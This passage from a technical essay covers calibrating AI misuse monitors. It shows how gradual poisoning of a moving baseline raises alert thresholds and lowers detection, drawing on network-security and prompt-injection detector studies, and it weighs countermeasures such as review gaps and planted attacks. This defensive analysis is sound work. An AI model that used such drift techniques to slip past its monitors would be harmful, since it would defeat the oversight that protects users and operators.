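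Helm and colleagues overstate their result on fixed windows. They write that the probability of a false alarm approaches 1 once a legitimate change exceeds k standard deviations. For normal data and a limit of three standard deviations, a change of 3.5 standard deviations puts only 69% of observations outside the limit, and it takes a change of about 5.3 to reach 99%. The general point still holds, because fixed limits do fail after a large enough change. They also assert that fixed limits catch hostile drift, but their proof doesn't cover this claim, which would require a clean baseline and an attack large enough to cross the limit.

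Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off, and that none can both tolerate all legitimate change and catch every hostile drift. If a legitimate change and a hostile one produce identical data, no rule that uses only those data can tell them apart, as Balachandran argued with two logs of identical scores. A monitor that also sees the agents' reasoning, tool calls or changes to memory might be able to distinguish them. Helm and colleagues expect that it would face the same trade-off, but they call this an open question.

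They also conjecture the reverse, that for any particular gradual attack someone could design a detector that catches it. An obvious candidate is a CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations over time instead of judging each observation alone. But if its reference values come from a moving window, it too comes to treat a lasting shift as normal, and if they come from a fixed window, it counts legitimate drift as deviation. Helm and colleagues suggest running a CUSUM chart alongside an ordinary chart, since fewer changes would escape both.

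Their chart tracks one number for a whole group, whereas a session monitor compares thousands of separate scores with a threshold. The bounds derived earlier still apply each time that threshold is updated, so the damage depends on the share of attacks in the current window.

### Evidence from network security

In network security, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) measured in *ANTIDOTE* how contaminated updates affected a detector for floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service. The detector used traffic volumes measured every five minutes on Abilene, a backbone network that linked US research institutions. It applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, then treated the first four directions as normal traffic and raised an alarm when the remainder was too large. Each week, its operators would retrain it on the previous week's traffic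 after removing anything it had flagged.

With clean training data, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. When contamination raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% during the training week, it missed 28%. When contamination instead built up over several weeks, raising traffic by 5% each week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks, and at 15% a week it missed more than 70%. Removing flagged traffic before retraining helped little, because in the slower cases the detector rejected only about 5% of the contamination.

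Rubinstein and colleagues ran the multi-week tests on artificial traffic with no long-term drift. The six months of real data varied so much that the detector performed inconsistently from week to week even without an attack. The results therefore isolate the effect of contamination, and the detector would have had more trouble on the real network.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an earlier abstract by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), reports that using more than four directions didn't protect the detector. The defence in the 2009 paper, also called ANTIDOTE, changes two other parts of the detector. It finds the main directions by measuring spread with the MAD instead of the variance. It then sets the threshold from the median and MAD of the remainders, assuming they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. The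 threshold had to change because the old one, which assumed normal remainders, was far too low for the robust model.

ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original detector on clean data. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that 10% contamination greatly worsened the original detector's balance between false alarms and missed attacks but only slightly affected ANTIDOTE's. Like the robust limits discussed earlier, ANTIDOTE still depends on an assumption about the tail. For a target rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 8.97 MADs above the median if the tail is assumed to be Laplace and 4.58 if it is assumed to be normal. In the worked example, where scores are normal, the Laplace threshold would be 6.05 and catch only 2% of attacks.

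### A cap on the attacker's share

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, asked how far contamination can move a baseline that the operator keeps updating. Their detector calculates the centre of its training data and flags any point farther than a fixed radius r from that centre. If it accepts a new point, it includes that point in the next calculation of the centre. They measured the centre's displacement D as a multiple of r.

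How far an attacker can shift a regularly updated baseline depends first on whether the detector discards old data. Suppose it starts with n points and an attacker supplies all i later points. If the detector keeps everything, the displacement D, measured in radii, can't exceed ln(1 + i/n). If it keeps only a moving window of n points, D can reach i/n. Once the attacker has supplied ten times as many points as the detector started with, the limit is 2.4 radii with full memory and 10 with a moving window. With full memory, each new point counts for less than the one before, which slows the displacement but also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to legitimate change.

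In a test on real web requests, Kloft and Laskov used a moving window of 250 points and put no limit on the attacker's share of the data. The detector accepted each of 20 kinds of attack before hostile data replaced more than 35% of the window.

A limit on the share changes this result. Suppose a fraction ν of new points are hostile and the rest average out at the original centre. A hostile point can pull the centre outwards by at most 1/n of a radius. A benign point pulls it back by D/n on average, so the pull grows with the displacement. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, and the average displacement can therefore never exceed

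ν / (1 − ν),

however long the attack continues. If 5% of the data are hostile, the bound is 0.053 radii. In a simulation with that share and 500,000 updates, the displacement closely followed the predicted curve.

This calculation assumes that the detector accepts all benign points. In reality, once the centre has moved, the detector may start rejecting benign points on the far side, which weakens their pull. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that restores an earlier, safe version of the detector and pauses updates if the false-positive rate exceeds α. The bound then becomes

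(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With 5% hostile data and an α of 1%, that is 0.063 radii.

For a monitor with a single score, the radius could be the distance from the mean to the threshold. In the worked example, a displacement of 0.053 radii would move the threshold from 3.09 to 3.25 and lower detection from 82% to 77%, a small loss for contamination ten times as high as the example's worst case. The guarantee holds only if the operator keeps the distance from the mean to the threshold fixed and excludes every session above the threshold from the next update. It does not cover an empirical quantile that includes those sessions.

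Later tests on industrial control systems suggest that some detectors are harder to shift. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to contaminate neural networks that learn to reconstruct a plant's normal sensor readings and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. They succeeded only for a few types and sizes of attack. On data from a water-treatment testbed, the detector withstood contamination for all ten attacks they considered relevant. This may be partly because physical readings constrain one another in a way that an AI user's prompts do not.

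Most AI providers can't cap the attackers' total share of the baseline because they don't know who the attackers are, but they can limit how many sessions each account contributes. If five accounts had sent the 5,000 attacks in the worked example, a cap of ten sessions per account would leave 50 attacks in the baseline, too few to matter. If 5,000 accounts had sent one attack each, the cap would remove none. The cap therefore works best when accounts are hard to create, but the distillation campaigns with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts show that they aren't always.

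A cap also makes the baseline less like real traffic. Suppose a few large business customers send half of all benign sessions, and their sessions score half a standard deviation higher than the rest. If a cap reduces them to 5% of the baseline, the threshold rises only to 3.14, and the false-positive rate over all benign traffic is 0.25% instead of 0.1%. The operator could set a separate threshold for each large customer, but that customer could then contaminate the data used to set it.

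### A gap before the present

Public health agencies deal with a similar problem when they watch for outbreaks, because the first cases of an outbreak raise the baseline for the following days. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), whose simplest rule, C1, compares today's case count with counts from the previous seven days. Another rule, C2, leaves a two-day gap, so its seven-day baseline runs from nine days ago to three days ago. Both raise an alarm when today's count is more than three standard deviations above the baseline mean.

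An AI provider could leave a gap in the same way. Suppose it handles 200,000 sessions a week and sets each week's threshold from five earlier weeks, or a million sessions. An attack begins in week 1 and accounts for 1,000 sessions every week from then on. Without a gap, the baseline is the previous five weeks, and a two-week gap moves it back by two weeks.

| Week of attack | Threshold, no gap | Detection, no gap | Threshold, two-week gap | Detection, two-week gap |
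|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.09 | 82% | 3.09 | 82% |
| 2 | 3.44 | 71% | 3.09 | 82% |
| 3 | 4.03 | 49% | 3.09 | 82% |
| 4 | 4.43 | 33% | 3.44 | 71% |
| 5 | 4.68 | 25% | 4.03 | 49% |
| 6 | 4.84 | 20% | 4.43 | 33% |
| 7 | 4.84 | 20% | 4.68 | 25% |
| 8 | 4.84 | 20% | 4.84 | 20% |

The gap delays the loss of detection by two weeks. In those weeks the monitor catches about 1,240 attacks that it would otherwise miss, but from week 8 onward the gap makes no difference.

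The gap is more valuable if reviewers use it to find attacks and delete them before they enter the baseline. In week 1, the monitor raises about 1,018 alerts instead of the planned 200. Without a gap, the number falls back to 200 by week 6, even though the problem remains. With the gap, it stays at about 1,018 for three weeks, and reviewers have two full weeks before the first attacks enter the baseline.

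A gap helps less against the after-effects of a short campaign. With a gap, attacks that stop after two weeks end before they can affect the threshold. Unless someone deletes them, they still enter the baseline later, and the monitor would catch only 49% of similar attacks in weeks 5 to 8. After that, they drop out of the window and the threshold recovers, which is one advantage of a moving window over a baseline that keeps all past data.

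The drawback of a gap is that the threshold adapts more slowly to legitimate change. If a new model raises benign scores by half a standard deviation, the old threshold produces about 960 false alerts a week instead of 200. A two-week gap prolongs this higher rate by two weeks, adding about 1,500 false alerts.

### Giving past outbreaks less weight

The Farrington method, which British epidemiologists published in 1996, reduces the influence of past outbreaks without deleting them from the data. It predicts this week's count from counts at the same time of year in earlier years, typically seven weeks from each of five years. After a first fit, it gives less weight to weeks whose counts were much higher than the fit predicted, and fits again. If a count is s standard errors too high, its weight is proportional to 1/s².

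Suppose a provider has weekly alert counts for 35 comparable weeks. The average is 200 across 34 of them, and an attack raised the count to 1,018 in the other. The plain average of all 35 is 223. If the high week is five standard errors above the fit, it gets a twenty-fifth of the normal weight, and the weighted average is 201.

The original method reduced the weight of any week whose count was more than one standard error above the expected value. That included many ordinary weeks, so the expected count was too low and the method raised too many alarms. A 2013 revision raised the cut-off to 2.58 standard errors. The same error would be worse for a threshold set at the top 0.1% of scores, because the highest-scoring benign sessions determine that threshold. An operator should therefore reduce the weight of whole weeks or accounts with unusual numbers of alerts, but not of individual sessions.

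Like screening, weighting works only if most of the past data is free of attacks. It also works best with several years of comparable data, which few AI products have.

### A frozen reference

An operator can keep an old, carefully reviewed baseline alongside the moving one and compare the two thresholds. In the example with weekly updates, the moving threshold rises from 3.09 to 3.44 at the first update after the attack begins. This rise is far larger than sampling error could explain in a baseline of a million sessions.

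Comparing the moving threshold with the frozen one is most useful when the moving threshold changes slowly. If it rises by 0.05 standard deviations at each update, after ten updates it is half a standard deviation above the frozen one. An operator who compares each threshold only with the previous one would see small rises that may look harmless and would never see the total.

The operator could also limit how far the moving threshold can rise above the frozen one until someone has investigated. With a limit of 0.1, the threshold in the example would stop at 3.19 and still catch 79% of attacks. But the limit would also apply when benign scores rise for legitimate reasons. If they rose by half a standard deviation, 0.36% of benign sessions would raise alerts until the investigation was over.

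A frozen baseline goes out of date, and the two thresholds then differ constantly even without an attack. The operator then has to review a new baseline and freeze it in place of the old one. Any attack already present in the new baseline would count as normal from then on. The chart in Helm and colleagues' simulations would have the same weakness in live use. They built its scale from the complete record, including later steps. A live version would need a fixed reference period, and hostile agents active in that period would distort everything measured against it.

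### Updates only after review

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues point out that retraining can both help and harm. A detector that changes regularly is harder for attackers to learn, but the old detector usually helps select the data for the new one, so a small weakness can grow over many rounds of retraining. They considered safe retraining an open problem.

One reason is that the simplest way to select baseline data, leaving out every session that raised an alert, lowers the threshold at each update even when the traffic is clean. Repeated deletion without investigation has the same effect in screening. The operator needs to return sessions to the baseline when reviewers judge their alerts benign.

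In the weekly example, reviewers would have to read the 1,018 highest-scoring sessions of each contaminated week to recover its clean threshold, but only about 200 in a clean week.

Huang and colleagues also describe a way to test data before using them, which the same group had tried on a spam filter. They trained the filter with and without each new message, and rejected the message if it made the filter noticeably worse on emails with known labels. This caught every message from one type of attack that aimed to make the filter block legitimate mail. After the rejections, the share of spam the filter recognized rose from 80% to 87%, but the share of legitimate mail it classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%.

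A single session barely moves a threshold based on a million sessions, so the operator would have to test whole weeks or groups of accounts instead. A week that sharply raises the threshold deserves a closer look before it enters the baseline, though it may not be contaminated.

Kloft and Laskov's rule restores a safe version when false positives increase. The rule needs labels, and because false positives also increase when benign behaviour changes, it can stop an AI monitor's updates just when the operator needs them. It makes most sense as a temporary measure while someone finds out why false positives increased.

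### When to recalculate

Guidance on control charts generally recommends recalculating limits in response to events rather than on a schedule. NIST's handbook advises engineers to leave the limits alone unless they have a good reason to change them, because a chart compares the present with the past and frequent changes would defeat that purpose. Its examples include a major change in the process, and at least 30 new data points from a process that hasn't changed. For an operator with a 0.1% target, however, 30 more sessions add almost no information about the threshold.

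For an AI monitor, a major change might be a new model, a new tool for agents or a new version of the monitor. A new monitor version always requires a new threshold, because scores from two versions may not be comparable. The operator can set this threshold by rescoring old, reviewed sessions with the new monitor instead of relying on new traffic. After a change of model, the old sessions can't be used this way because they came from a different model, so the operator may have to accept a temporary threshold with more false alerts.

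The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-based medical devices get some changes approved in advance. The maker submits a plan that lists the intended changes, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. An operator could write a similar plan for a threshold, stating how large a change requires a review and who approves it. Deciding this beforehand makes it harder to raise a threshold just because reviewers have too many alerts.

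Infrequent updates have much the same effect as a gap. Suppose the operator recalculates the threshold once a quarter from all of the previous quarter's data. An attack that starts just after an update faces the clean threshold for 13 weeks, and then detection drops from 82% to 20% in one step. If the attack starts halfway through the quarter, the next update lowers detection to about 40% and the one after that to 20%. A quarterly schedule therefore gives reviewers more time to find the attack than a weekly one, but a harmless change in benign scores can cause false alerts for up to three months before the threshold begins to adjust.

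## Thresholds set from trusted examples, planted attacks or review capacity

A threshold doesn't have to come from unlabelled traffic. Process engineers calculate control limits from data to describe how a process varies. A designer or customer sets specification limits, which state the requirements a product must meet, as JMP's *Control Limits in Control Chart Builder* (2026) explains. A bolt may have to be between 9.9 and 10.1 millimetres wide to fit its hole, whatever widths the machine has been producing. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* points out that the two kinds of limit have no relationship, so a stable machine can make bolts that are all too wide.

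No monitor score is dangerous in itself, but the operator can choose a threshold to meet a requirement, such as flagging 95% of known attacks or sending reviewers at most 1,000 sessions a week. Attacks hidden in the log can't change the requirement, but finding a threshold that meets it takes data or estimates. Each source of these needs its own assumption in place of a clean baseline.

### Trusted benign sessions

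The operator can calculate the threshold from sessions that are unlikely to be attacks, such as staff sessions, vetted customers' sessions or synthetic sessions. This reduces contamination, but it assumes that the trusted sessions score like benign sessions in real traffic, especially among the highest scores.

In the worked example, if staff sessions score half a standard deviation lower than other benign sessions, a threshold set from them gives a false-positive rate of 0.48%, the same as if benign scores had risen by that amount after the threshold was set. If staff do more security work than customers and score half a standard deviation higher, the threshold is 3.59 and the false-positive rate is 0.02%. Detection falls from 82% to 66%, below the 71% from an unscreened log containing 1,000 attacks.

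In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured such errors for detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to real users' prompts from the ToxicChat dataset. The MTK detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the benign prompts, depending on the language model. HiddenDetect flagged only 2.6% on one of the four models.

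MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with stored examples, some of them from Dolly. The researchers kept those exact prompts out of the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts still got low scores. The stored Dolly examples can't fully explain why MTK exceeded 5%, because a detector that uses no stored examples and only measures how improbable the text is also exceeded 5% on all four models.

A threshold that is too low can make a detector look better than it is. On Llama-2, with the threshold set from Dolly, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families but flagged 23.6% of benign ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set from ToxicChat, the false-positive rate fell to 5.4% and average detection fell to 57%.

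Trusted sessions can also be harder to classify than real ones. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on synthetic sessions, sessions bought from vendors and sessions from deployment. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the deliberately challenging benign sessions in its validation set, and it detected 93.1% of harmful passages. Ordinary programming work should trigger alerts less often than those sessions, so an operator with the same 5% target for ordinary traffic could probably use a lower threshold and detect more harmful passages.

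Cisco, which sells detectors for attacks on AI systems, calibrates them on benign scores alone because known attacks reflect past tactics. The paper behind its method, *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), describes benign traffic as comparatively stable and attacks as changing rapidly. This is reasonable for some security products, but less so for an AI agent whose users keep giving it new kinds of work. Cisco's rule of thumb is to collect 16/p benign samples for a target rate p, which gives the rate to within about 50% either way. A 0.1% target therefore requires 16,000 trusted sessions, more than the staff of many companies will produce quickly.

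The operator has to check separately that the trusted sessions are clean and that they are representative. The operator can use account records and a random audit to check that the sessions are clean. To check that they are representative, reviewers can apply the threshold to real traffic and count how many of the alerts are false.

### Known attacks

A threshold can also be set by requiring the monitor to flag a given share of known attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for the first stage of their two-stage system so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They could accept so many flags because a flag at the first stage only triggers a check by a better classifier, whose threshold they set using WildChat.

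The worked example shows how quickly the problem worsens. The last column gives the detection rate for new attacks that are harder to recognize, which score 3 on average instead of 4.

| Known attacks flagged | Threshold | Benign sessions flagged | Harder attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 90% | 2.72 | 0.33% | 61% |
| 95% | 2.36 | 0.93% | 74% |
| 99% | 1.67 | 4.7% | 91% |

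Contamination of the log does not affect these thresholds. They rely instead on future attacks scoring at least as high as the known ones. The results of Tehabsim and colleagues give little reason to expect that. With MTK's ToxicChat threshold on Llama-2, the detector caught 93.6% of attacks from AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreak prompts, but only 3.4% of requests translated into Zulu. An operator who had tested only AutoDAN would have badly overestimated how well the monitor worked.

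Detection can also change more abruptly than normal curves suggest. For one family of attacks, whose prompts end in an optimized string of text, MTK's detection rate jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Nearly all of these attacks scored in a narrow band just below the original threshold.

One way to test the assumption is to leave out one family of attacks at a time, set the threshold from the others and measure detection on the missing family. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) designed such a test in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* for monitors that reject an image classifier's mistakes. They compared thresholds set on ordinary images alone with thresholds set on ordinary images plus the threat to be tested, the eight other threats, or all nine. When they chose thresholds to maximize F1, a common measure that combines precision and detection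 rate, 116 of 864 thresholds rejected every test image, which they attributed to the imbalance between examples to accept and examples to reject. Setting a threshold from a required detection rate avoids this problem because the calculation doesn't depend on the number of benign examples.

A threshold set using a varied set of old attacks may still fail when the setting changes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. When the attacks moved into documents, one detector passed real attacks with high confidence and flagged 40% of benign documents. Raising its threshold would have let through more attacks, and lowering it would have blocked more benign documents.

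### Planting attacks in live traffic

Airports measure how well security officers detect threats by planting fictitious ones in their real work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The officer gets immediate feedback after pressing the button that reports a threat. At many airports, EU rules require officers who find too few planted threats to retrain. The planted images also keep officers in practice, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

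An AI company could insert labelled attack sessions into the stream that its monitor reads. Unlike a separate test set, these would test the whole process that leads to a final decision, including the human reviewers. The company could estimate an 82% detection rate to within about 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 planted attacks, or about 7.5 points with 100. It could then lower the threshold until the monitor flagged the required share of them. The planted sessions need a marker that the monitor can't see, so that the company can remove them from the log before using it to calculate any threshold.

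There is good evidence that planted threats reveal differences between officers. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats seen by 728 officers over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers whose hit rate on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

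The absolute rates were less reliable. Officers found 79% of the items in covert tests and a higher share of the planted ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers judge planted images from one airport, and estimated that 34% had visible artifacts or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags. Planted AI attacks could be unrealistic in similar ways, for instance if they all came from new accounts or stated their harmful purpose in the first message. In the worked example, if planted attacks score 4 on average and real ones score 3, the operator would measure 82% detection at a threshold of 3.09 when the true figure is 46%.

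Detection rates on planted threats can also rise because the threats become familiar. The officers' hit rate rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this was skill and how much came from seeing the same images again. A monitor retrained on planted attacks could likewise get better at detecting those attacks without getting better at detecting others. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large collection of planted items that represents the real ones. Covert tests offer a further check. For an AI monitor, a team with no access to the planted set could write its own attacks, and the operator could compare the detection rates on the two sets.

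### Labelled outcomes and risk control

If labels are available for both benign sessions and attacks, the operator can set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on either kind of error. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, did this for monitors that score a model's output step by step and raise an alert as soon as one score crosses the threshold. In their paper a low score means danger, so the rule here is turned round. Let n be the number of labelled benign sequences and K(t) the number of them that would raise an alert at threshold t. The operator chooses the lowest t for which

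(K(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The chance of an alert on a new benign sequence is then at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets. The calculation uses the same count as the conformal p-value, with each sequence represented by its highest score. The labels replace the clean baseline. A stricter version replaces the observed rate with an upper confidence bound, so the limit holds for all but a small share of calibration sets.

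The same method can limit missed attacks, which none of the methods based only on benign data can do. With m labelled attacks, M(t) of which score at or below t, the operator chooses the highest t for which

(M(t) + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ β,

where β is the share of attacks that the monitor may miss. With 99 labelled attacks and a β of 10%, the threshold can miss nine of them, so it lies just below the tenth-lowest score. In the worked example that would be near 2.72, with a false-positive rate of about 0.33%. An operator who also insists on a 0.1% false-positive rate needs a better monitor, because no threshold meets both requirements.

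Schirmer and colleagues tested the limit on false alerts with solutions to math problems, where a wrong answer counted as unsafe, and with two sets of harmful exchanges. One set contained conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, and the other, FineHarm, contained single exchanges. The researchers compared their rule with e-valuators, which are sequential tests. After each step, an e-valuator estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in an unsafe sequence than in a safe one, and it raises an alert when this ratio is high enough. Its guarantee covers the whole sequence, however long it runs, if the estimated ratios are accurate.

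The simple threshold did about as well as the e-valuators. It kept false alerts within the limit on all the datasets, while one version of the e-valuator exceeded the limit at targets of 5% and 10% on one model's mathematics. An e-valuator caught the most attacks in the red-team conversations, and the simple threshold caught the most on FineHarm. The simple threshold also raised its alerts earlier, about halfway through the wrong solutions it caught. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm with a scoring model trained for the task, but stayed below 80% on the red-team conversations with a general-purpose safety model.

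The guarantees assume that the labelled and future sequences are exchangeable. The limit on missed attacks is guaranteed only if future attackers behave like past ones, so the formula doesn't remove the weakness of thresholds set from known attacks. The operator can test the assumption by holding out the most recent labelled sessions and checking the error rates on them.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how such a check can fail. Gao set thresholds for monitors that predict whether an agent will obey instructions planted in its tools' output. The thresholds should have kept false alarms at or below 10% with 95% confidence, but two of the monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. On another benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent benign task templates. The method needs at least 29 for a 10% target and 59 for a 5% target, so it set no threshold. Setting no threshold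 is better than setting an unsupported one, provided that someone notices the monitor is off.

### What reviewers can read

Many operators know their review capacity better than their false-positive rate. If reviewers can read B of the next N sessions, the operator can send them the B highest-scoring ones. The operator doesn't have to assume that any particular sessions are benign, and the workload never exceeds review capacity.

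Hidden attacks still reduce detection, however. A list of the top B sessions works like a quantile threshold with α = B/N, so the α/ε ceiling applies to it too. If reviewers can check 1,000 sessions out of a million, and 5,000 of the million are attacks, they find at most a fifth of the attacks. A single red-team exercise with 1,000 high-scoring sessions could push every real attack off the list.

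Setting the threshold by review capacity doesn't require a clean baseline, but it assumes that attacks are few compared with the number of sessions reviewers can read. Reviewers can check this by looking at the lowest-scoring sessions they read. If almost all of those are attacks, many more must lie just below the threshold.

A fixed threshold makes the shortage of review capacity easier to see. With 5,000 attacks and a threshold of 3.09, the queue would grow to 5,090 sessions, while a list of the top 1,000 always has 1,000 entries. Reviewers who can't read the whole queue could read a random 1,000 sessions from it. They would find about 800 attacks, compared with nearly 1,000 if they read the top 1,000 sessions, but they could estimate how many attacks were in the sessions they didn't read.

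Review capacity has to be measured in the same units as the alerts. Gao points out that if each of ten steps in a benign task has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, the task has a 40% chance of raising at least one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per action, a 50-action agent run would raise at least one alert 4.9% of the time. If reviewers read whole runs, the operator should therefore rank runs by their highest action score instead of ranking individual actions.

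### When an alert is worth its cost

The operator can also decide how much reviewing to pay for. If a review costs C and reviewing an attack prevents harm worth H on average, a session is worth reading when

P(attack | score) × H > C.

If reviewing a session costs $10 and reviewing an attack has a benefit, H, of $1,000, reviewers should read every session with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. If they recognize only 80% of the attacks they read, H falls to $800 and the cut-off rises to 1.25%.

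To turn this into a threshold, the operator needs ε and the two distributions of scores. Let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the densities of attack and benign scores. By Bayes' rule, the condition becomes

f₁(s) / f₀(s) > (1 − ε)/ε × C/(H − C).

In the worked example the ratio on the left is e^(4s − 8), so the threshold is

t = 2 + ¼ ln[(1 − ε)/ε × C/(H − C)].

With the same $10 and $1,000, the results are:

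| Attacks per million sessions | Threshold | Alerts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.98 | 1,600 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 2.58 | 5,900 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 2.17 | 19,600 | 97% |

This threshold falls as attacks become more common, because each alert is then more likely to be worth reading. An operator who thinks reviews are worthwhile should therefore review more as attacks increase. A quantile threshold prevents this because it fixes the alert rate, and it rises instead, to 4.84 in the last case.

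The method's weakness is that its inputs are hard to know. A tenfold error in H moves the threshold by about 0.58 in the example. For attacks that could do very great harm, the formula can require more review than anyone can supply. If each attack did $1 million of harm and there were 1,000 attacks per million sessions, reviewers would have to read a fifth of all traffic. The operator would then need a cheaper first stage of review, such as a second classifier. Gao gives a similar formula that weighs the benefit of detection against the cost of alarms, but he didn't measure the cost of reviews or of blocked work.

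The operator also cannot assume that a monitor's score is the probability of an attack. *Confidently Wrong* reports a detector whose average calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and what actually happened, was 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 for real attacks. Most inputs were benign, so the overall average hid the failure on attacks. Reviewers can check the probabilities in a stratified audit, which the operator may need anyway to estimate ε, by comparing the share of attacks in each band of scores with the predicted share.

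### Comparing thresholds from two sources

An operator with both a trusted sample and a deployment log can calculate a threshold from each. If the deployment threshold is clearly lower, the trusted sessions probably score higher than ordinary ones, as a set of deliberately difficult sessions would. Hidden attacks don't explain the difference, because they can hardly lower a threshold. If the deployment threshold is higher, the log may contain attacks, benign users may behave differently from the trusted group, or both may be true.

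Chance can also produce a gap. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) split one dataset at random in 20 different ways, and a threshold meant to give 5% false positives gave between 2.4% and 8.6%. In the worked example, with a trusted sample of 10,000 sessions, a gap below about 0.18, or two standard errors, could easily be due to chance. Contamination of 0.1% would produce a larger gap than that, but 0.02% would not.

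One of Gao's failed thresholds was the fifth-highest of 100 benign calibration scores, and 14 of 75 new benign cases exceeded it. By Gao's exact calculation, the probability of 14 or more doing so would have been 0.17% if all the cases had come from the same distribution, so the calibration cases and new cases almost certainly came from different distributions.

The rest of the score distribution can help to separate the explanations. These are the scores that mark the middle and the top of the log in the worked example:

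| | Median | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sample | 0.00 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Log with 5,000 attacks | 0.01 | 2.55 | 4.84 |
| Log where benign scores are 0.5 higher | 0.50 | 2.83 | 3.59 |
| Log with both | 0.51 | 3.02 | 4.85 |

Attacks raise the highest monitor scores but barely change the median, while a general change in use shifts the whole distribution. When both are present, the median shifts with the change in use, and the top 0.1% of scores shifts much further than that change can explain. But a few thousand legitimate security researchers could raise the highest scores in the same way, so the table can only indicate where to look.

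The operator can also calculate how many attacks it would take to explain the gap. If a trusted threshold should flag a share f of benign sessions and actually flags a share a of the log, then attacks alone can explain the excess only if

ε ≥ (a − f) / (1 − f).

In the log with 5,000 attacks, the trusted threshold of 3.09 flags 0.509% of sessions, so the log would have to contain at least 4,090 attacks. For MTK on Llama-2, the Dolly threshold was meant to flag 5% of prompts but flagged 20% of the WildChat prompts labelled benign. At least 16% of those prompts would have to be attacks to account for the excess, which is hard to believe. Tehabsim and colleagues also removed the prompts with obvious signs of jailbreaking, and the result hardly changed. Both findings suggest that the extra flags came mainly from a difference between curated and real prompts.

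The most direct test is to read a random sample of the sessions that score between the two thresholds. In the log with 5,000 attacks, about 4,090 sessions score between 3.09 and 4.84, and three-quarters of them are attacks, so a random 30 would include about 23. If reviewers found no attacks in 30 sessions, they could be 95% confident that attacks made up less than about a tenth of the sessions in that range, and the operator could look for a change in use. Until someone has read the sample, the lower threshold is safer if missed attacks are worse than extra reviews. If the cause turns out to be the half-point rise in benign scores, using 3.09 in the meantime adds about 3,800 false alerts per million sessions.
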